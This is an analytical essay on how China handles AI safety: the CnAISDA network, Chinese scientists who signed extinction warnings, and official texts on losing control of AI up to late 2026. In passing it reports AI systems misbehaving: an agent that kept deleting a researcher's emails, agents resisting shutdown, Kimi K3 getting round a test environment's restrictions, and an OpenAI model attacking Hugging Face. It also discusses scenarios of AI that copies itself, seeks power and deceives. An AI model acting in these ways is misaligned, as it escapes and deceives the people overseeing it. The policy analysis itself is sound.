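The evidence for this reading is mixed. Tsinghua's English report on the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" near the end. Thirteen months later, in *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026), the same institute put development first again. People who had carefully chosen the order for foreign readers would probably have kept to it. The rest of the name varies too. In her English article on the launch, Fu called the body a "network", which is the literal translation. The official "association" avoids confusion with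 the international network of institutes. Some of the variation may come from translators who were not told which version to use.

Other differences are harder to attribute to translators. Singer and colleagues give the title of the Paris event as "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", while Tsinghua's report gives its theme as "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application". Both are in English, but only the first mentions safety.

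### The founding text

At the launch, the association shared a document with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in both languages. The third is that scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, and set thresholds for early warnings about AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks" to people.

The Chinese version also includes "catastrophic or existential" (灾难性或生存性), so the most alarming word was kept for Chinese readers. However, it omits the thresholds and calls only for early warnings about such systems. This could matter in practice because, with thresholds, developers agree in advance that certain test results will trigger an alarm, such as a finding that a model can explain how to make a pathogen. Otherwise, somebody has to decide each time whether a result is worrying enough, probably over the developer's objections.

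The first proposal, that the world should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, is more radical than it looks. It is hard to reconcile with the open-weight models that many Chinese developers release, and that Fu praised the same week, but the document doesn't address this conflict.

Like the 2021 norms, the proposals have no legal force. The eight founders urge others to act but do not commit themselves to testing a model or withholding one. They went further than the norms in one respect, by including the words "existential risks" in a text that they, two of them think tanks under a ministry, presented as China's contribution. The closest the science ministry's committee came in 2019 was to mention "increasingly advanced AI".

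### No staff and no budget

The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. It tests advanced models, for example to see whether they could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had any staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. They concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad.

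The comparison makes China look weaker than it is, because the member institutions have plenty of researchers. CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already test models for content the government dislikes and for dangers such as advice on making chemical weapons, though Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* adds that BAAI does some technical work, but that its most significant contribution to safety is probably promoting international cooperation.

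CnAISDA cannot act on its own. If Yao heard that a Chinese model might be able to copy itself, he would have to persuade one of the network's members to test it, and he might also need the developer's permission. With a budget and staff, he could have it tested the following week. The British institute also relies on developers' cooperation, but it can decide what to work on. Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks. The Chinese network is more unusual in its concern with catastrophic risk, since neither France nor India mentioned loss of control when they announced theirs.

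Fu wrote in February 2025 that the association had government support, but Concordia AI noted that no official had yet confirmed this publicly. Singer and his co-authors reported later that year in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission had since confirmed it publicly. The commission has real power over the economy, so its approval matters. That approval doesn't seem to have come with money, since the association still had no staff, budget or Chinese website.

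### What CnAISDA has done since

In July 2025 the association held several panels with foreign experts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, on subjects including AI agents and ways to verify developers' claims. It also relaunched a set of promises by Chinese companies. An industry alliance close to CAICT had first published these in December 2024 with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The companies promised to fund safety teams, try to make their own models misbehave before release, and let outsiders see more of their work. CAICT then asked them to report by mid-March on what they had done.

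The new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, did not sign this time. The promises are voluntary, and there is some reason to doubt that companies will keep them. Zhipu AI had made similar international commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as had 01.AI and MiniMax around the time of the Paris summit, but AI Frontiers reports that none of the three had fulfilled them. It also describes compliance elsewhere in the world as patchy.

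In March 2025, the American government put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with organisations it considers a threat. Americans can still talk to BAAI's researchers, but the exact limits on technical exchange are unclear, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it. This hurts CnAISDA more than it would a body with domestic duties, because its main work is talking to foreigners.

The association was still active in 2026. In March, some of its experts met the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues on AI safety, at Tsinghua. Its most recent known event was a closed meeting it held in Shanghai on 18 July for more than 70 people, including delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. Tsinghua's institute describes the meeting in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

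Yao opened the meeting by naming three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", by which he presumably meant that people who rely on AI will lose the ability to think for themselves. He also presented his team's progress on automated tests for the most advanced models. Other speakers discussed safety benchmarks and a scheme for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is. An AI safety institute would do these things, but the speakers presented them as the work of Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association still seems to be a place where members present their own research to foreigners, as it was at the start.

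If the government decided it wanted an institute to test every leading model, it could easily build on CnAISDA's existing experts, name and foreign contacts. But CnAISDA may also make that decision less likely, because China can now point to it when foreigners ask about its AI safety institute.

### Zeng's institute in Beijing

Zeng's own institute has a narrower base but probably does more of the testing itself. Singer and colleagues compare it to a safety institute for the city of Beijing, which ranks as a province, and say it appears to evaluate Chinese models. Zeng cited its work on 94 classes of safety threat when he spoke to Senator Sanders. The institute has no national mandate, though its name can easily mislead foreign readers because journalists often write "Beijing" when they mean the Chinese government.

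Zeng also directs the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Superalignment is research on keeping an AI under control, or at least well disposed, when it is much more intelligent than its makers. The city government awards the title "Beijing Key Laboratory", so a public authority has officially recognised a laboratory whose purpose includes superalignment. This is a concrete sign of acceptance, although Chinese cities give such titles to a great many laboratories.

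### Chinese seats on international panels

Zeng has also served on international advisory bodies. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page from his research group on brain-inspired AI, lists a World Health Organization group on AI in health from 2019, two UNESCO groups on AI ethics from 2020 and 2022, and the UN's advisory body on AI. The secretary-general created the UN body in October 2023, three months after Zeng warned the Security Council of extinction. Its members also included Zhang Linghan, whose view is quite different from Zeng's: she prefers to keep immediate risks separate from uncertain ones.

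UN appointments mainly reflect the UN's opinion of a person. The expert advisory panel of the 2025 International AI Safety Report is better evidence of China's views, because governments nominated its members. China nominated Zeng, who had signed the Statement on AI Risk, when it could have chosen someone who had never mentioned extinction. It may have chosen him because he knew the foreign scientists, but it evidently didn't think his signature disqualified him.

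Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser to the same report, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers. Singer and colleagues write that three leading Chinese scientists helped oversee it, but they name only Zeng and Zhang. The third was probably Yao. Advisers could comment on drafts. The report reviews evidence and recommends no policies, so China took on no obligation by taking part.

The newest panel is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which grew out of an agreement at a UN summit in September 2024. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They include Song Haitao, head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026). Song is not known to have signed any of the warnings.

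### Who sits where

The last column shows whether a person has signed a text that explicitly warns of extinction or existential risk, and gives the year of the first such text. "None known" means the person is not among the known Chinese signatories of any of the nine international documents. Some of the seats listed are not current.

| Name | National committees | CnAISDA | International panels | Signed a warning |
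|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Governance (chair), strategic | Yes | – | 2024 |
| Zeng Yi | Governance, AI ethics subcommittee | Yes | UN advisory body, AI Safety Report, UNESCO, WHO | 2023 |
| Huang Tiejun | Governance | Through BAAI | – | 2024 |
| Gao Qiqi | Governance | – | – | 2024 |
| Zhou Bowen | Governance | Yes | – | None known |
| Li Renhan, Yin Qi | Governance | – | – | None known |
| Gao Wen | Strategic | – | – | None known |
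| Zheng Nanning | Strategic | – | – | None known, but warned in a speech |
| Andrew Yao | – | Yes | AI Safety Report (probably) | 2023 |
| Fu Ying | – | Spokesperson | – | 2024 |
| Xu Wei, Wei Kai | – | Yes | – | Only the 2025 Shanghai statement on deception |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | – | – | AI Safety Report | 2023 |
| Zhang Linghan | – | – | UN advisory body | None known |
| Song Haitao | – | – | UN scientific panel | None known |

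Seven of these people have signed an explicit warning, and all seven have held a recognised position from which they could advise the state or speak for China. Signing did not end anyone's access. Zeng, for example, signed the pause letter and the extinction statement in the spring of 2023, and has since represented China on the AI Safety Report's panel, become dean of an institute in Beijing and joined the leadership of CnAISDA. He would probably not have received all of these roles if the authorities had considered his warnings disloyal or ridiculous.

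Influence is much harder to establish. Suppose a ministry appoints an adviser, she asks for a ban on AI that copies itself, and the ministry issues one a year later. She may have persuaded the officials. They may also have already decided on the ban and appointed her because she agreed with it, or taken the idea from a foreign report that she had read too. The list of members would be the same in all three cases. Minutes or dated drafts could settle the matter, but Chinese advisory bodies rarely publish either.

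The kind of seat also matters. Most of the signatories' seats are on bodies that issue non-binding texts, or in an association that owns nothing. Xue is the main exception, because he also advises the State Council directly and belonged to both of the science ministry's committees. Gao Wen, who has signed none of the warnings, has lectured the Politburo on AI. There is no public record of Zeng, who has signed six of the nine documents, doing so. A short talk to the Politburo may have more influence than many years on a committee, depending on what the speaker says and whether its members are already inclined to agree.

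## Loss of control in official documents

In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance asked everyone who works with AI to ensure that it is always under human control. Xi Jinping made the same request in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, using the same sixteen Chinese characters. In the years between, Chinese officials also began to describe dangers such as an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for power, but they did so in non-binding documents. China's binding rules on AI deal mainly with the content chatbots produce and the harm they do to users.

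### Who has to do what

Official texts in China differ in force. The legislature and its standing committee pass laws, which bind everyone. Regulators write more detailed rules, which can carry fines. Frameworks and most technical standards are advisory unless a binding rule refers to them. A Party decision or a speech by Xi places no direct duty on companies, but officials have to act on it, and it often leads to rules.

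| Date | Text | On control of AI | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI should always remain under human control | Nothing; it is a diplomatic proposal |
| July 2024 | Decision of the Party's Third Plenum | A system for supervising AI safety | Officials must set one up, by 2029 at the latest |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | Future AI might copy itself and compete with humans for control | Nothing; it is advice |
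| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Officials should build these |
| September 2025 | Second version of the framework | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first | Nothing; it is advice |
| October 2025 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision | The state must strengthen these; developers have no new duty |
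| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" | Developers should get better at stopping and undoing improper behaviour |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI should always remain under human control | Officials must take it as guidance |
| September 2026 | 2026 version of the framework | AI increasingly deceives people | Nothing; it is advice |
| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi*, a Party journal | AI could threaten human survival | Nothing |

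The texts with the most alarming content require the least. The only law among them mentions neither human control nor its loss.

### From a slogan to a scenario

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for countries in his Belt and Road programme. The Initiative calls on developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, and to keep it under human control. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that stop other countries from developing AI. A government could therefore support the Initiative out of concern about control or a desire for better access to advanced technology. The text does not mention extinction, and it gives developers no instructions for a system they cannot control.

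The decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that planned reforms for the next five years, covers AI safety in half a sentence. The Chinese word it uses, *anquan*, can mean either safety or security. The same passage deals with natural disasters, workplace accidents, food, medicines and biosecurity, so the drafters may have been thinking of large accidents. But the words just before the mention of AI concern cybersecurity, so they may have been thinking of hackers. A study guide for Party officials went further, saying that AI bears on the fate of all humanity and must always remain controllable.

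Two months later, the AI Safety Governance Framework included the first explicit scenario of loss of control, according to Reuters. The standards committee TC260 published the framework under the guidance of the internet regulator. The framework states that a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power cannot be ruled out. It lists this last, after many more ordinary risks.

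Self-awareness adds little to the danger. An AI that had copied itself onto thousands of computers would be just as hard to remove whether or not it was self-aware. But many readers associate conscious machines with science fiction, so they may skip the rest of a text that mentions self-awareness.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He talked at greater length about developing AI, including China's need for its own chips and software. State media publish Xi's remarks at study sessions and ministries treat them as instructions, although the sessions pass no resolutions.

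The regulator's second framework, from September 2025, described a more alarming scenario, in which AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and then begin to gather resources and seek power. The regulator made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. In a commentary on the regulator's website, an expert explained that this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. Chinese regulators often publish such commentaries alongside a new text. They are not official policy, but the regulator chooses which ones to publish, and this one linked loss of control to human survival more directly than the quoted parts of the framework do.

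The system that Xi asked for relies on monitoring and emergency response, which work best when danger grows gradually. If AI became far more intelligent in a week, officials might get the warning too late to act. Strict tests before each large step in AI development would suit this scenario better, but the plans that officials must carry out do not include them.

The legislature's standing committee amended the Cybersecurity Law a month after the second framework, and the new article on AI took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, the state supports research on algorithms, builds up data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. Because all these duties fall on the state, a regulator could hardly fine a developer under the article, but it could now cite the article as the legal basis for binding tests for dangerous abilities.

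### Agents that ignore orders

In May 2026, the internet regulator and other authorities issued guidelines on AI agents that listed "operational loss of control" alongside familiar problems such as security flaws and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). The agent that kept deleting a Meta researcher's emails is an example of such loss of control.

Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to discover, block and recover from such behaviour. Reuters calls this a requirement, but Chinese guidelines normally rank below formal regulations. A company could also improve very little and still claim to comply.

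Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Zeng Yi had made much the same point to Senator Sanders a few weeks earlier, and had warned that people may not have time to intervene. If a warehouse agent makes 2,000 decisions a day, checking each one for ten seconds would take its user more than five and a half hours, so most users would approve nearly all of them without reading them.

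By September 2026 the authorities were responding to events that had already happened. According to Mint, the regulator wrote in that month's version of the framework that AI was becoming better at acting for people, interacting with the physical world and deceiving. Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America connects the new framework to recent incidents, including agents that resisted attempts to switch them off.

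Sacks also describes a separate report on the risks of frontier AI, from a group with links to the regulator. Like the framework, the report is advisory. It covers dangers ranging from attacks on power, transport and health care to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. Its recommendations include evaluation before deployment, which would suit the sudden-leap scenario. Sacks writes that a reader could easily mistake the report for an American or European memo.

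### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference, in front of foreign guests. His passage on safety contained hardly anything new. The phrase about human control was in the 2023 Initiative, and the list that runs from laws to emergency response came from the April 2025 study session. He also asked people to take "intrinsic and derivative" risks seriously, which resembles how the regulator had sorted risks in its second framework.

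The phrase appeared in a document that Xi announced in 2023, but in Shanghai he said it himself, which matters to officials and the people who write for them. Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences in Guangxi, quoted the passage in *People's Daily* that December and called it the fundamental guide. He asked for close monitoring of high-risk systems, records that auditors can check, people who can take over when a system fails, and safety requirements at every stage from a model's development to its retirement. Xi's words don't require these measures, but they allow a cautious official to propose them without seeming alarmist.

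The rest of the speech had a different emphasis. Xi compared AI to a fine horse and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. A commentator on *Qiushi*'s website explained that AI would stagnate if it were stable but slow, and that speed without stability would be reckless. That doesn't help an official who has to choose between the two. Xi also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, which Mint took as a criticism of American limits on chip exports.

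### The "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's main theoretical journal, published an article warning that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs, who reported this in English, adds that the article doesn't call for a slowdown. Matt Sheehan considers the article's language on existential risk the strongest to have appeared in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

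Some Chinese readers think "explosion" is too strong a translation of 智能爆发, the phrase used in *Qiushi*. The phrase can also mean a burst of intelligence, and Chinese researchers usually call the runaway process 智能爆炸. The translation affects how fast the writer seems to expect AI to improve, but it matters less for the threat, because a threat to human survival is alarming at any speed.

The article's authority is harder to determine, and it may express only the journal's own view. The article is probably Qing Yuan's piece on the practical challenges of global AI governance, which *Qiushi* put online on 14 November. Party publications often use pen names, so "Qing Yuan" may be one person or a group of editors. Either way, an article under that name has much less authority than one by Xi, whose speeches *Qiushi* regularly publishes.

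If the leadership had adopted a new position, other official outlets would probably have repeated it. The next two weeks brought little sign of that:

- On 26 November the head of a think tank with links to China's intelligence services wrote about AI on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. His concerns were deepfakes, manipulation and biased algorithms, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026).
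- On 27 November a column on *Qiushi*'s own website recommended Qing Yuan's article to readers. The columnist kept Xi's line about human control but left out the explosion and the threat to survival, and suggested that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and disaster relief.
- On 1 December Zhang Hongshi named loss of control in *People's Daily*, but as a danger to public safety and ethics.

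In late November the *Global Times* also insisted that China was not going to have an AI "freak-out", now or later.

*Qiushi*'s publisher had already printed quite different opinions. In June its magazine *Red Flag Manuscripts* published an essay by Yang Jianlei, who wrote that panic about machines replacing people was a fog that could lead to strategic mistakes. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Zhong Yan wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. He explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the world into paper clips because that is its only goal. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's warning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

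The November sentence therefore looks like an opinion that the Party allows rather than a new official position. It is still significant because the editors of *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, evidently thought they could print that AI might threaten human survival. Scholars who share that fear can now cite the journal.

### What companies have promised and published

In December 2024, 17 companies made voluntary safety promises, including one to let outsiders see more of their work. Concordia AI later looked at 13 developers and found that three had published results of risk evaluations.

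Ten developers that published no tests may still have run them. Some may also have shown results to the government, since providers of public chatbots register their algorithms with the regulator, which reviews them before launch. But Sacks writes that this review mainly checks whether a model meets the censorship requirements. Testing how a chatbot answers questions about the Party does not show whether it would copy itself.

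Jie Cai, who studies AI safety at Tsinghua, told the *New York Times* that the industry often ignores talk of threats to humanity because people in it think AI is still at a very early stage and care most about its abilities. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, relayed the remarks.

Developers elsewhere have since discovered weaknesses in their models through incidents, and Chinese developers face the same risk. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Reuters. Its weights are open, so Moonshot cannot recall it. Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from outsiders but do not require them to.

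Binding rules have had a much more visible effect. When Sacks visited China in the summer of 2026, many companies told her they were worried about complying with new rules on companion chatbots, which can lead users to harm themselves. Some had removed their AI agents from app stores. That September, China's highest court ruled that people who make or sell AI systems can be liable for injuries and damage to property. The risk of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to test for dangerous behaviour even if no rule mentions loss of control, but only for harm that would leave a victim able to sue.

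### A test in September 2026

Chinese state media reported the American warnings. On 10 September the website of *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper, carried a *Global Times* report about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The headline referred to a "doomsday warning", in Cowhig's translation.

Chinese official statements became hostile after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development on Saturday 12 September. The next day, the *Global Times* wrote that his proposal seemed reasonable at first but had the hidden aim of cutting China off from American hardware and expertise and preserving the American lead. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reported this, citing *Newsweek*. On Monday, a foreign ministry spokesman called the American appeals "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook.

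Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published his own essay that Sunday. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) counts six principal risks in it. Chen put political security first. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026) explains that he feared hostile forces would use AI to undermine China's political system and ideology. The other five risks were attacks on critical infrastructure, foreign spies harvesting sensitive data, restrictions on technology exports, threats to social control, and the use of AI in war. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible dangers to Chinese infrastructure. The Straits Times points out that the essay does not mention human extinction.

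Chen's omission of extinction is only weak evidence that he thinks it is impossible. He may have left it out because a minister of state security deals with hostile people, and an AI that had escaped everyone's control would not be working for any of them. But he did mention export restrictions, so extinction can't have been high among his worries.

On the same Monday that the foreign ministry called American fears exaggerated, another part of the state published the 2026 version of the framework, which includes a similar warning about AI that deceives people.

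The two positions can be reconciled, because the foreign ministry was objecting to a slowdown and the regulator had never asked for one. A government can prepare for loss of control and still refuse to slow down, especially when an American executive proposes the slowdown along with tighter limits on Chinese chips. Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown, so the refusal was not unique to China.

The episode still gives some idea of how seriously the leaders take the warnings in the frameworks. If they had believed that a sudden leap in intelligence might soon endanger everybody, they would have had good reason to explore Amodei's offer and bargain over the chips. They evidently thought that falling behind the United States was the greater danger, or that the leap was a long way off.

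### Tracing the words back to scholars

Chinese officials may have adopted the language of control because scholars persuaded them to. The best evidence would be a distinctive phrase that appeared in a scholar's text before it appeared in an official one, ideally with a record of who drafted each.

The sixteen-character phrase about human control appeared in the 2021 norms of Xue Lan's committee, then in the 2023 Initiative and Xi's 2026 speech. The term "agile governance" was in the same committee's 2019 principles and later appeared in the Initiative. Xue is its best-known advocate in China, though the World Economic Forum has also used it. Both examples show that an expert committee's wording can end up in China's main diplomatic texts.

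But a ministry official may have written either phrase for the committee to approve. Both phrases are also mild, since a person could want AI under human control merely because they worry about faulty self-driving cars.

The descriptions of AI that copies itself and seeks power are closer to the scholars' fears, but their origin is less clear. In February 2024 the standards committee behind the framework advised developers to watch for self-replication. The next month, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing, called for a prohibition on AI that copies itself and seeks power, and presented the idea to senior officials. A scenario about such an AI appeared in the framework six months later, but this does not clearly show the scientists' influence, because the committee had already raised self-replication. Its drafters could have found the idea abroad, since OpenAI had reported in March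 2023 on tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources.

Timing is even weaker evidence of influence on Xi's speech. Guancha, a Chinese news site, reported that on 4 July 2026, thirteen days before Xi's speech, Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI and that the risk of extinction had always existed. Xi's sentence about control was nearly five years old by then, so his speechwriters did not need Zeng's speech to write it. Zeng's conversation about superintelligence in *People's Daily*, published on 9 January, shows that an editor was interested, but not that Xi's speechwriters were.

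Since July, similar wording has been even weaker evidence of scholars' influence, because scholars can copy it from Xi. In *Guangming Daily* on 19 November, Ai Zhiqiang and Zhu Lingling, who teach at a university in Zhejiang, opened with a quotation from his speech and then discussed the need to prevent AI from escaping control. Someone who saw only their article and a later regulation might think they had inspired the regulation.

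The clearest evidence of academics' influence is still that two scientists with an interest in international AI safety worked on the 2025 standards, though nobody has shown which sentences they wrote. Sacks reports that academics with government ties have proposed making AI providers prove they are not responsible for harm, instead of making victims prove that they are. If the courts or the legislature adopt this proposal, that will be much better evidence of influence than a shared phrase about control, because the proposal is unusual and specific and its source is known.

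### Standing in international talks

China has published warnings about loss of control in English, issued them on international occasions and paired them with things it wanted from other countries. A government would do the same if it wrote about loss of control to gain standing abroad.

Xi announced the Initiative two weeks before the British AI summit at Bletchley Park. The framework has an official English version. His Shanghai speech coincided with the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which had 29 founding countries, according to Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026). A commentator for Xinhua, the state news agency, described the organisation and China's earlier initiatives as the work of a responsible major country that provides public goods to the world. In the same speech, Xi made both his demand for human control and the demand about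 national security that Mint interpreted as a complaint about chips.

The *Qiushi* article also appeared a few days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The article may have been preparation for the meeting, or the journal may have been joining a widely reported discussion. China's own record of the meeting gives few details.

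China's interest in its international standing explains when and where officials raised these risks better than it explains what they said. The explicit references to human survival were on a regulator's website and in a Party journal, where most readers are Chinese, while Xi's passage on safety in Shanghai discussed risks and control in general terms. If the warnings were mainly for foreigners, the most alarming ones should be in the texts that foreigners are most likely to read. The guidelines on agents don't fit this explanation well either, because they deal with the daily work of Chinese developers.

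The foreign ministry's response in September also fits this explanation poorly. A government that wanted Western scientists to see it as a serious partner on extreme risk could have welcomed Amodei's essay and argued about his terms, but the ministry called the appeals fearmongering. However, China may care more about its reputation among developing countries, which have more to gain from training places and cheap models than from American proposals to slow down.

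### The Party's interest in control

The Party has its own reason to dislike technology it can't control. If this were the main reason official documents refer to loss of control, the strictest rules would probably protect the Party's hold on information, and security officials would probably write about AI mainly as a threat to political order.

The binding rules of 2023 require public chatbots to uphold core socialist values. Chen put political security first among his six risks. In *Study Times*, Fu Xiaoqiang, the head of the think tank with intelligence links, asked for stronger central Party leadership on national security, faster lawmaking on AI, and a national network that would use AI to detect threats in real time. He regarded AI partly as a means of control. He wanted officials to prepare for the worst, but Hoje Macau mentions no scenario in which AI escapes human control.

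According to the Singapore newspaper Zaobao, Xi said in a speech that *Qiushi* published in December 2026 that the Party will not stay in power for long if it cannot cope with the internet. When he turned to AI, he asked for labels on AI-generated content and action against misuse.

This explains why the binding rules are mainly about content, but it doesn't fully explain the frameworks. A Party that worried only about its own power would have little use for a scenario in which a self-aware machine competes with all of humanity. The scenario seems more likely to have come from specialists who had followed the technical debate, and whose superiors saw no reason to object, since an AI that escaped all human control would also escape the Party's.

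Officials' interest in control can also make them less worried. A *New York Times* interviewee pointed out that the Chinese authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity and take away people's phones, and asked how anyone could persuade the Party that something living in a computer was a threat. Such confidence would explain why officials describe loss of control so vividly but require so little of developers. But it is justified only if they would notice the problem in time and the AI would be running in China. OpenAI did not notice its model's attack on Hugging Face in time, and cutting off Shanghai's electricity would not stop a copy on a server in Brazil.
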